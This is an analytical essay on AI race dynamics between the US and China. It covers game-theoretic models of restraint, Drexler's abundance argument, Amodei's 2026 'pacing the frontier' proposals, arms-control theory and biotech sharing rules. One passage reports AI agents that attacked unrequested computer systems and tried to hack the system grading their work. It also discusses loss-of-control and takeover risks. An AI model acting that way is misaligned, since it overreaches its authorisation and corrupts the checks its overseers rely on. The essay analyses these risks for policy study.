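Drexler says in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that abundance "addresses motivation; it doesn't address security". In the illustration, a country with 500 units that spent 5% a year on its armed forces would be spending 25 units annually, 50 times its entire original holding. Neighbouring countries would notice the weapons this bought, even though the country's own citizens would barely feel the cost.

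This is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to guard their relative power even when AI makes all of them richer. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, describes such a future in a fictional but internally consistent scenario. By 2030, American AI has produced nearly a century's worth of progress in areas such as cancer treatment and poverty reduction, along with a shield that makes incoming missiles useless. The result is an "AI Cold War" in which great prosperity exists alongside advanced preparations for war.

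Drexler's own payoffs show the security problem, because they make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival cooperates, a state gains 5 points by seeking domination. If the rival seeks domination, a state that does the same replaces a certain loss of 100 points with, say, an even chance of gaining or losing 100.

If a shared danger or an agreed penalty takes 10 points from any state that seeks domination, cooperation becomes the better response to a cooperative rival, and the game is a trust dilemma. Abundance makes cheating less tempting but no less dangerous to the victim. Because a state that wrongly trusted its rival would lose so much, each would still have to be about 95% sure that the other would cooperate.

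Drexler proposes using AI to build defences. He argues that a rival's wealth threatens nobody unless the rival can use it to attack. AI could help countries design and produce enough defensive systems to make an attack pointless, and help them check that the other side's systems were defensive. In Robert Jervis's terms, this would move the world from the most dangerous kind of security dilemma to the safest.

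The plan would remove much of the danger if it worked, but building the defences safely requires some of the cooperation they are supposed to make possible. If only one country had a shield that stopped every missile, it could attack without fear of retaliation. Drexler therefore wants countries to deploy such systems together and to build confidence in small steps. He hasn't shown that these defences are technically possible, and acknowledges that the question needs more research.

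### Has prosperity made war rarer?

Income per person has risen by about 1,400% since the start of the industrial revolution, according to *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024). The paper predicts that people will cooperate more as they grow richer, but it also cites a study that could not establish statistically that war deaths per head have declined. Two of the deadliest wars in history came after more than a century of industrial growth. The great powers have fought one another much less since the 1950s, but nuclear weapons and alliances may explain this just as well as wealth does.

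Laboratory evidence fits Drexler's argument somewhat better. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the second player rejects the offer. Players reject unequal offers less often when the sum is larger, which suggests that people worry less about fairness when rejecting an offer costs them more. But accepting a poor offer in the game doesn't give the other player the means to attack later.

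Scholars have studied the link between trade and war much more closely. Supporters of the commercial peace argue that countries avoid fighting partners whose goods and markets they need. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British writer Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable, because war would wreck the credit and commerce on which modern economies depended. Four years later, Britain and Germany went to war although each was among the other's main trading partners. Angell had called war futile rather than impossible, and he was arguably right about the damage it would do, but understanding that damage was not enough to prevent the war.

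Statistical studies disagree about whether trade reduces conflict. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, in *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (1997), found that pairs of countries that depended more on trade with each other had fewer military disputes between 1950 and 1985. Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that extensive economic ties made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig offered a partial explanation in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008). Trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with the rest of the world makes it more likely, because each depends less on the other. Dale Copeland (1996) argued that expectations of future trade matter more than current trade. For example, Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after losing access to American oil and seeing little hope of regaining it.

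These studies mostly concern dependence rather than wealth, and AI might increase wealth while reducing dependence. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario, rather than a forecast, in which robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, cheap solar power replaces imported fuel, and states need less from abroad. They would lose a reason to keep the peace while becoming better prepared for war. If the commercial peace depends on mutual need, abundance could weaken it.

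Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that developed countries have less reason to conquer land, because their wealth comes mainly from skills and capital that a conqueror would find hard to exploit. AI could strengthen this effect by making natural resources less important, or weaken it by allowing a conqueror to run automated factories and data centres without the cooperation of local people.

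Growth may also be uneven. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that AI-driven growth might ease tensions, but note that analysts since Thucydides have blamed uneven growth for wars. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, show how quickly a gap could widen, using an example in which two countries' economies follow the same accelerating path, but one is a single period ahead. The leader's economy is about 20 times the size of the follower's at one point and about 150 times its size one period later. Both countries grow richer throughout, but splitting the total equally would by then require the leader to give up nearly half of what it had.

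MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that a country could dominate the others by claiming resources in space, without fighting a war or making anyone poorer. Everyone might still be better off on Drexler's measure of resources, but the other countries' security would depend on the leader's restraint.

### Belief and timing

Drexler's argument can affect policy only if leaders believe that the growth is coming. In 2018 he complained that officials found none of the technologies he considered realistic to be credible. Expert opinion has since moved somewhat towards him. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But even if economic growth also became ten times faster, at 35% a year, the economy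 would take 23 years to grow a thousandfold, which is longer than most politicians plan for. Sceptics add that new ideas still have to pass through procurement and production.

Drexler's record as a forecaster gives officials another reason for doubt. In the comments on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader cites an evaluation of predictions that seven futurists made in 1995. Drexler came last. He had expected working molecular assemblers and uploaded human minds by 2026. Another comment credits him with predicting in 1986 that a global hypertext system would exist within a decade, and says that he has almost stopped predicting dates. His argument about incentives doesn't depend on a particular date, but a government deciding whether to restrain itself now needs some idea of when the benefits will come.

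In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler (2024) wants analysts in rival countries to prepare plans while their governments continue to compete. When AI visibly begins to transform the economy and the military balance, leaders could use those plans to redirect their arms industries towards verified defences. He thinks the change might take years, or only months if AI advances quickly enough.

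A late change of course is politically easier than an early one, but it would come at a dangerous time. Drexler warns that if one power became confident of winning, its rival might strike first. The rival might, for example, explode nuclear weapons high above the sea near the leader's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would disable data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. The rival would be gambling that the leader would respond in kind rather than with a deadlier attack.

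Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before human-level AI or in the race itself. Drexler's plan has to work in both situations. Rendall and colleagues think that disbelief in superintelligence may currently make preventive war less likely, since leaders won't risk a nuclear war over something they regard as science fiction. If leaders come to believe in a thousandfold increase in wealth, they will probably also take seriously the possibility that a rival could use the same technology to disarm them.

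## Do shared dangers support coordination better than shared benefits?

An AI system that escaped human control could ruin both great powers. Since 2013, researchers have built mathematical models to study whether fear of such a disaster would lead competitors to hold back. In these models, shared danger is the main reason for restraint, and shared benefits change how much danger is needed before competitors hold back.

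### From enmity to trust

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given level of skill and chooses how much care to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is also its chance of building a safe AI, so a team that wins with a care level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

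Each team values building a safe AI itself at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose skill can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. With *n* teams and an enmity of *e*, each team chooses a care level of 1/(*ne*), or full care if that is above 1. Two teams with an enmity of 1 therefore take half the possible care, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If their enmity falls to 0.5, both take full care and the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams and the same enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%.

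More information makes this race more dangerous. If the two teams with an enmity of 0.5 know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42%, because a leader with a close rival takes less care over safety to stay ahead.

A serious limitation of the model is that a disaster is never worse than total defeat, so a team has no reason to fear disaster more than a hated rival's success. A government that thinks AI could kill its whole population would probably fear disaster more.

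Americans who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that rival governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argued from these same beliefs that a race would be extremely dangerous.

One danger is that China would start a preventive war to stop the United States from building superintelligence first. China might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race. The United States could try to hide the project, but its electricity use, chips and researchers would be hard to conceal. China might also not attack because it expected to win the race, but the race would then be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

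Katzke and Futerman also expected that a race would make loss of control more likely. Superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage only if it improved too suddenly for others to keep up, and such sudden improvement would leave its builders little time to adapt their methods of control. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their country. The United States might then lose its democracy while trying to defend it against China.

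For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman saw the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing against a restrained rival is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1, and restraint against a racing rival is worth 0. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine.

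Another of their examples shows why shared danger may not be enough. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, and American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They would go ahead, even though they believed they were risking human extinction. They would hold back only if they thought the chance of China building it was below 10%.

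### How much fear does restraint need?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a state to prefer a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

Their model has two states and four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, measures how far one state leads in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 when the two are equal.
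- The winner's advantage, *W*, measures how much better first place is than second. It runs from 0, when second place is just as good, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is low, even a small lead makes victory likely.

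Each state either pauses to make its work as safe as possible or races. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction is often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In an earlier survey, the estimated risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. The 15% is a reasonable figure within that range, but it isn't the result of a calculation, and no survey question was specifically about a race between two states.

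A simplified illustration shows how *W* and *C* work together. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely. A state that races alone runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, and if it avoids one, it wins 80% of the time. Mutual restraint is then worth 1 − 0.5*W* to each state, and racing alone is worth 0.85(1 − 0.2*W*) − 0.15*C*. Pausing is the better reply to a pausing rival if

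*C* > 2.2*W* − 1.

For restraint to be worthwhile, *C* has to exceed 1.2 when the winner takes everything, but only 0.1 when second place is worth half as much as first. In both cases, the difference in value between victory and catastrophe has to be more than 2.2 times the difference between victory and defeat. Shared benefits reduce the loss from defeat, so less fear of catastrophe is needed to make restraint worthwhile.

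Coordination becomes easier when the winner's prize shrinks or when both states share a benefit, such as a cure, that they would lose in a catastrophe. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 1 and coordination requires that a catastrophe do at least 1.2 in damage. Cutting the prize to 0.5 lowers that threshold to 0.6, and adding a shared benefit worth 0.5 lowers it further to 0.1. If the prize stays at 1, the same shared benefit lowers the threshold only to 0.7. A cure therefore helps even when the winner still gains a great deal of power, but it helps less than an equal cut in the winner's prize.

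The illustration is slightly more favourable to restraint than the full model, in which the 15% risk applies only if the racing state wins. Under that rule, the thresholds rise from 1.2 and 0.1 to 1.5 and 0.25. Neither version counts the benefits lost by waiting. If the delay from a joint pause reduced the value of AI's benefits by a tenth, the thresholds in the illustration would be about 1.5 and 0.6. The second threshold rises more because the states have more benefits to lose in that case.

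Roussel and colleagues found that their four variables produce four "worlds". The table shows values of *C* calculated from their formulas for a winner-take-all race with low technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1). The states are equal in every row except the one for subversion, where one state leads by 0.2.

| World | What happens | Cost of catastrophe, *C* |
|---|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both states race. | Below 1.6 |
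| **Trust** | Both pause if each expects the other to, and both race otherwise. | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| **Safe harmony** | Each state pauses whatever the other does. | Above 8.9 |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the follower races. | 1.4 to 3.6 |

In the subversion example, the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If the leader were cautious and the follower raced, the follower's chance of winning would rise from 12% to 38%, but the leader would still be more likely to win. The leader has less to gain from taking risks, so fear of catastrophe makes it slow down before the follower does.

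Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence favours restraint because it makes skipping safety work less likely to decide who wins the race. If this uncertainty (σ) rises from 0.1 to 0.2, equal states enter the trust world at a *C* of about 0.8 instead of 1.6, and safe harmony at 2.2 instead of 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out a lot. Each state chooses once between pausing and racing, both states have the same view of the danger, and the race ends when one of them succeeds. In reality, the loser could still build a dangerous system of its own. A government may have to think about the next election as well as its rival. More competitors would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain.

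They also argue that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. As evidence they cite polls, a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatories, President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety and new government AI safety institutes. The evidence about public opinion is fairly strong. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and has dismissed fears of AI, so the trend among governments is much less clear.

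### Restraint that each side can see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing firms that want to maximise their profits and can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

The model includes a safety threshold, the level of AI capability that safety research and public institutions can handle. This threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can improve its AI by racing. There is no danger unless the more capable firm exceeds the threshold, after which a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that pace themselves once they reach the threshold improve their AI only as fast as the threshold rises.

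The following numbers are invented. A firm that races increases its own profits by 20% a year and reduces its rival's by 10%. Each firm's profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace themselves. The safety threshold rises at half the speed of a racing firm. For simplicity, the annual risk of disaster is the same no matter how far the firms go above the threshold.

If racing brings a risk of disaster below 5% a year, the extra growth is worth the danger and no agreement to slow down can last. Between 5% and 10%, either joint racing or a joint slowdown can last. Each firm would prefer that both slow down, but a firm that slowed down alone would lose 10 percentage points of growth. Above 10%, the danger outweighs even that loss, so a firm would slow down although its rival always races, and joint racing can't last.

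In the middle range, a small loss can be enough to keep a race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses about 1.5% of its expected profits. It therefore races, although both firms would do better if they could slow down together.

Shared benefits can make restraint harder in this model. If a rival's progress barely hurt a firm, racing together would raise profits by almost 20% a year, while pacing together would raise them by almost 10%. Both firms would race unless the risk of disaster reached nearly 10% a year, about twice the earlier threshold. But they would agree on when to slow down, so distrust would no longer be much of an obstacle.

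Shared benefits reduce the reward for getting ahead in Roussel and colleagues' model, but increase the reward for moving quickly together in Fudenberg and Koh's. Both effects could be real. A government that expects AI to cure diseases for everyone has less reason to fear coming second, but also less reason to accept a delay.

Secrecy makes joint pacing harder to sustain. If firms can hide new capabilities until they release a product, one of them can race and build a lead before the other responds. Suppose the firms in the example value profits 15% less for each year they have to wait. If the risk is below 5% a year, joint pacing fails even when firms are fully open. At 6%, it survives only if a firm cannot hide its progress for more than about two years, and at 8% that limit rises to about eight years. Above 10%, it can last no matter how long firms hide their progress.

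Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that openness can make it safer. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their level of care only once, so they can learn how close the race is but can't respond if a rival cuts corners on safety. When competitors can respond, a firm that expects its rival to notice has less reason to cut corners.

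Governments differ from Fudenberg and Koh's firms in several ways. They care about their citizens' lives as well as money, which should make them more cautious. But they can sabotage or attack each other, and they may be better at keeping secrets. They may also disagree about where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it would be to cross it, whereas the firms agree on both.

### When governments disagree about the danger

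The simplified illustration uses a 15% risk, which is one possible estimate. For other levels of risk, the next table shows how bad a catastrophe must be for pausing to be the better response to a rival that pauses.

| Risk of catastrophe if one state races | *C* needed if the winner takes everything | *C* needed if second place is worth half as much as first |
|---|---|---|
| **15%** | 1.2 | 0.1 |
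| **5%** | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| **1%** | 29.2 | 14.1 |

Suppose both governments put the loss from a catastrophe at 5 and expect the winner of the race to take everything. If Beijing sees a 15% risk of catastrophe, it will pause as long as Washington does. If Washington sees a 1% risk, it will race anyway. One government's fear isn't enough to prevent a race, because the less worried government can start one by itself. Shared benefits don't solve this. Even if second place were worth half as much as first, Washington would pause only if it put the loss above 14.

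Informed people disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News. A few weeks later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, analysts told ABC that out-of-control AI could threaten both countries, but they disagreed about how likely that was. They didn't expect substantial cooperation soon, though they thought modest steps might lead to closer ties.

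Even a government that sees a 1% risk might want to slow down if it considered human extinction far more than 30 times as bad as losing a race. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, took this view when scientists discussed whether a test might set fire to the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman recount that he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Vice President JD Vance fears enslavement to Chinese-controlled AI and draws the opposite conclusion. The two men seem to rank defeat and extinction differently, though Vance may just think extinction is much less likely.

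### The proposals to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on "pacing the frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he explained that two developments had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress.

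The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might take over computers across the whole internet.

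Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models are much more useful to study, so even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he has survived an early-stage cancer himself, so he knows that a delay would make patients wait longer for cures. He is betting that the added safety would be worth the delay.

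His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could check safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Fudenberg and Koh consider such evaluators useful because they reduce how long a company can hide its progress.

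Leaders of other American companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, responded by voicing support for slowing down. Altman also slowed his own company's work and wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He mentioned only American competition, and executives find it harder to explain what they would do about China.

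Amodei has worried about China for some time. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted him describing China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI and saying, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." His September essay called a Chinese lead a serious risk to national security. In the terms of Roussel and colleagues' model, he thinks both *C* and *W* are high. He wants to slow down because of the danger of losing control, but is unwilling to stop because China might win.

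Two months later, Amodei made this position more explicit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed American legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that in early December he said a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last.

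Export controls help the United States slow down safely because they make it harder for China to catch up. But they also give China a reason to reject a joint slowdown, since it would be agreeing to stay behind. In the subversion example, if the winner takes everything, the follower will pause alongside the leader only if it puts the harm of catastrophe above about 3.6. If second place is worth half as much as first, the figure falls to about 1.3. Shared benefits therefore matter most to the state that is behind, in this case China. China would find an American offer to slow down more attractive if it could expect to live well and safely without winning.

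Critics have attacked Amodei's plan from opposite sides. Some say it gives too much away. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump that whoever wins in AI wins. This objection is stronger against a slowdown by American companies alone, which is all that Amodei and Altman can deliver without government help, than against one that China joins.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had mostly asserted the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrated it. A slightly better model doesn't obviously lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. And if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, Americans might not be able to control it either. If Bauschard is right, the winner's advantage is smaller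 than Amodei believes, so it would take less fear to persuade the two countries to hold back.

Other critics suspect that government limits on AI would mainly protect the companies that already lead. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without taking away their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That may help persuade Washington and other companies, but Beijing could reasonably see it as a reason to refuse.

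### Simulated races

No government has yet had to decide whether to hold back a superintelligence, but people have played the role of governments in simulations. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and described them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Teams representing the United States, China and large technology companies from both countries chose policies and research projects, some in secret. Dice settled uncertain results, including whether the most advanced AI was safe.

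Shared danger rarely led teams in the games to show restraint. Teams agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI together in only a few games, and usually at least one party cheated. Companies often spoke to governments about the importance of safety while neglecting it in their own research. In almost every game, the organisers explicitly offered teams the chance to delay the most advanced AI for safety reasons, and no team ever took it.

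Players who understood the danger still raced when they thought their rivals would. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe.

But the games are only weak evidence about real governments. Teams had their own victory conditions, which gave them a reason to compete, and nobody could die in a simulated catastrophe. The organisers designed the game, ruled on players' moves and drew the conclusions themselves. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. In games with a treaty, they sometimes asked each team privately whether it wanted to cheat, which may have encouraged cheating.

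The games may be more useful for showing what the players feared. The losing side often launched a cyberattack or military strike to stop the leading side from deploying its AI. Good outcomes usually required teams to recognise the danger early and build trust over several years of game time. The organisers came to believe that rivals also need to agree that both democratic and authoritarian governments will keep their independence, whoever builds the most powerful AI.

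Such a guarantee would lower the winner's advantage more directly than a shared cure could. A government that expected to survive a rival's victory would have less reason to race or attack, even if it still disliked coming second. But the guarantee would face the same commitment problem as any other promise by a future winner.

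## Can AI for medicine be shared without sharing military power?

Governments can share a technology safely if they can separate its peaceful use from its military use. Smallpox vaccine was easy to share for this reason. Nuclear technology was harder because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. AI for medicine includes both kinds of technology. An AI-designed drug is of little use to a rival beyond treating patients, but the chips used to design it could also run a cyberattack.

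### Telling the uses apart

Nearly every technology has civilian and military uses, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and failed to agree on limits for others. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, attributes much of this difference to two features of the technologies.

The first feature is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. When the uses are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspections to detect cheating. The second feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors checking one use of a widespread technology may learn secrets about many others, so states are reluctant to let them in.

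| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Fewest obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement needs intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
| **Many uses** | States watch from a distance or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) | Agreement nearly always fails (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

Rockets show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could then tell them apart, and the two countries limited their missiles without inspecting each other's sites.

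Arms control in space became harder over time. A 1967 treaty kept nuclear weapons out of orbit without inspections, because American officials were confident they could spot a violation. Later, engineers developed spacecraft that could dock with satellites to repair or sabotage them, and both armies and businesses came to depend on space. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American systems.

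It is as hard to tell from outside what a nuclear plant is used for as it is with a spacecraft, but nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they raised no wider military objection, and states without nuclear weapons later accepted inspections.

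Biotechnology became harder to control as it became more useful. Before the 1950s it had few uses, and in 1925 states agreed not to use biological weapons in war, a ban whose violation would be easy to see. Molecular biology then spread through medicine and industry. Vaynman and Volpe count modern biotechnology among five technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. It is the only one of the five covered by an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly violated it.

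Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 weapons technologies, some of them in more than one period, which gave them 29 cases. They graded 23 cases as strongly supporting the theory, one as moderately supporting it and five as neutral. That is an impressive record, but they judged both the technologies and the fit themselves. The group where they expect failure also has only five members, and one of these, motor vehicles, is weak evidence because states had hardly any reason to ban them.

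Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join that group. Inspectors would have to examine the inner workings of an AI system to learn what it was for, and no state would want to show them software that also runs its weapons and businesses. They therefore suggest rules about behaviour rather than capabilities. For example, two states could agree not to use AI against each other's power grids. Each could detect a breach without inspecting any software, but only after the attack.

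This forecast goes beyond their evidence. Their data leave out technologies, such as electricity, that merely improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. Their theory is also about limiting weapons, whereas a government that wants to share something can more easily choose things that the recipient cannot turn into weapons, which leaves it nothing to inspect.

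### From pills to chips

Finished medicines are the safest thing to share. A rival could copy a drug, sell it or give it to wounded soldiers, but none of these would change the military balance much. The buyer faces the larger risk, because it may come to depend on a supplier that could stop deliveries in a crisis.

A rival's companies can use published results, such as the protein structures in the AlphaFold database, to develop competing drugs, and its military laboratories can read them too. Most knowledge about a disease is far more useful for treating people than for harming them. But the small part of biology that studies what makes pathogens more dangerous needs review before publication, because nobody can take a published finding back.

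Patient data carry risks unrelated to weapons. A genome can identify a person and their relatives even without a name attached. An intelligence service could use medical records to find officials it might blackmail, and a police force could use genetic data to track a minority. A rival's companies could also train commercial models on the data. Hospitals can reduce these risks by keeping their records in the country and taking turns training a shared model on them, so that only the changes to the model cross the border. Some private information may still leak, since models can memorise parts of their training data.

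Narrow biological models predict protein shapes or design new molecules. A rival could use them to improve crops and industrial enzymes, or to help develop a biological or chemical weapon. The two kinds of work can look the same from outside. But these models cannot steer a drone or break into a computer network, which puts them close to nuclear technology on Vaynman and Volpe's scales. An owner that keeps a model on its own server can refuse suspicious requests, as Google DeepMind could when it launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. That November, DeepMind released the code and began giving the trained model to academic researchers on request. Once a rival has its own copy, the owner cannot see what the rival does with it or take it back.

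A general-purpose model that can summarise medical papers and plan a clinical trial can also find flaws in a rival's software, sort through intercepted messages and help build its own successor. Such a model belongs in Vaynman and Volpe's hardest group. Providing access through a server gives the owner some control, but rivals can still train their own models on its answers.

Chips are riskier still, because they let a rival build models that the supplier has never seen. The owner can use the same chips to search for a cancer drug and later to train a military system. This is one reason the United States restricts chip exports. But inspectors can count chips, which they can't do with copies of software. A government could also lend computing time in its own data centres for medical work, and cut off any user who broke the terms.

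Medicines and published results are safe to share, and they could give a state much of what it needs to cure its patients. A state that wants to invent its own medicines also needs data, models and chips. China wants to be a leading producer of drugs, so American offers of finished medicines would meet only part of its aims.

### Restrictions on both sides

The BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025, is the main American law on Chinese biotechnology companies. It bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and stops recipients of federal grants and loans from spending that money on them, according to Inside Government Contracts' *What the Updated 1260H List Means for Biotechnology Procurement* (2026). Private companies can still hire these firms for work that involves no federal money.

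An earlier bill named five companies, including the genetics firm BGI and WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for other drug makers. Congress removed the names before passing the law, as Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) explains. Instead, the White House budget office must publish a list of companies by 18 December 2026. It must consider foreign control and the risks of giving a company access to sensitive biological data, according to K&L Gates' *BIOSECURE Act What You Need to Know* (2026).

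Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025) estimates that the law's restrictions could take up to 970 days to apply, which would be August 2028. Baker McKenzie's *United States The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law* (2026) lists exceptions for overseas health care and declared public health emergencies. Congress evidently wanted to keep Chinese biotechnology available in an emergency.

WuXi AppTec's case shows how hard it can be to distinguish medical companies from military ones. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi to its list of Chinese military companies, which would very likely have brought it under the BIOSECURE Act. WuXi sued, calling the decision arbitrary and "the product of political pressure", according to CNA's *US judge blocks Pentagon from listing WuXi as Chinese military-linked firm* (2026). A federal judge blocked the listing in August, and the Pentagon withdrew it in November.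 The court's order was only preliminary, and the Pentagon kept the right to list WuXi again, according to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026) in China's state-run *Global Times*.

Strider (2026), an American company that sells intelligence about such risks, says it has found more than 800 Chinese biotechnology firms with links to the military or security services. The number alone doesn't show how many are dangerous, since a firm that sells vaccines to an army is linked to the military but may have nothing to do with weapons.

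In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology. According to Owens and Bettelheim (2026), in *New scrutiny for China biotech deals*, officials fear biological weapons, brain-computer interfaces for surveillance, and too much reliance on Chinese supplies. The proposed definition of prohibited technology includes vaccines, antibodies and ordinary drug compounds. Hardly any of these could serve as weapons, so such a broad rule makes sense mainly as a defence against dependence and industrial competition. The Treasury acknowledged that restrictions could create "significant public health risks".

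Other American rules limit China's access to medical data. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has prohibited most deals that would give China access to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, with exceptions for drug approvals and many clinical trials. The National Institutes of Health has closed its restricted databases of patient data to Chinese institutions.

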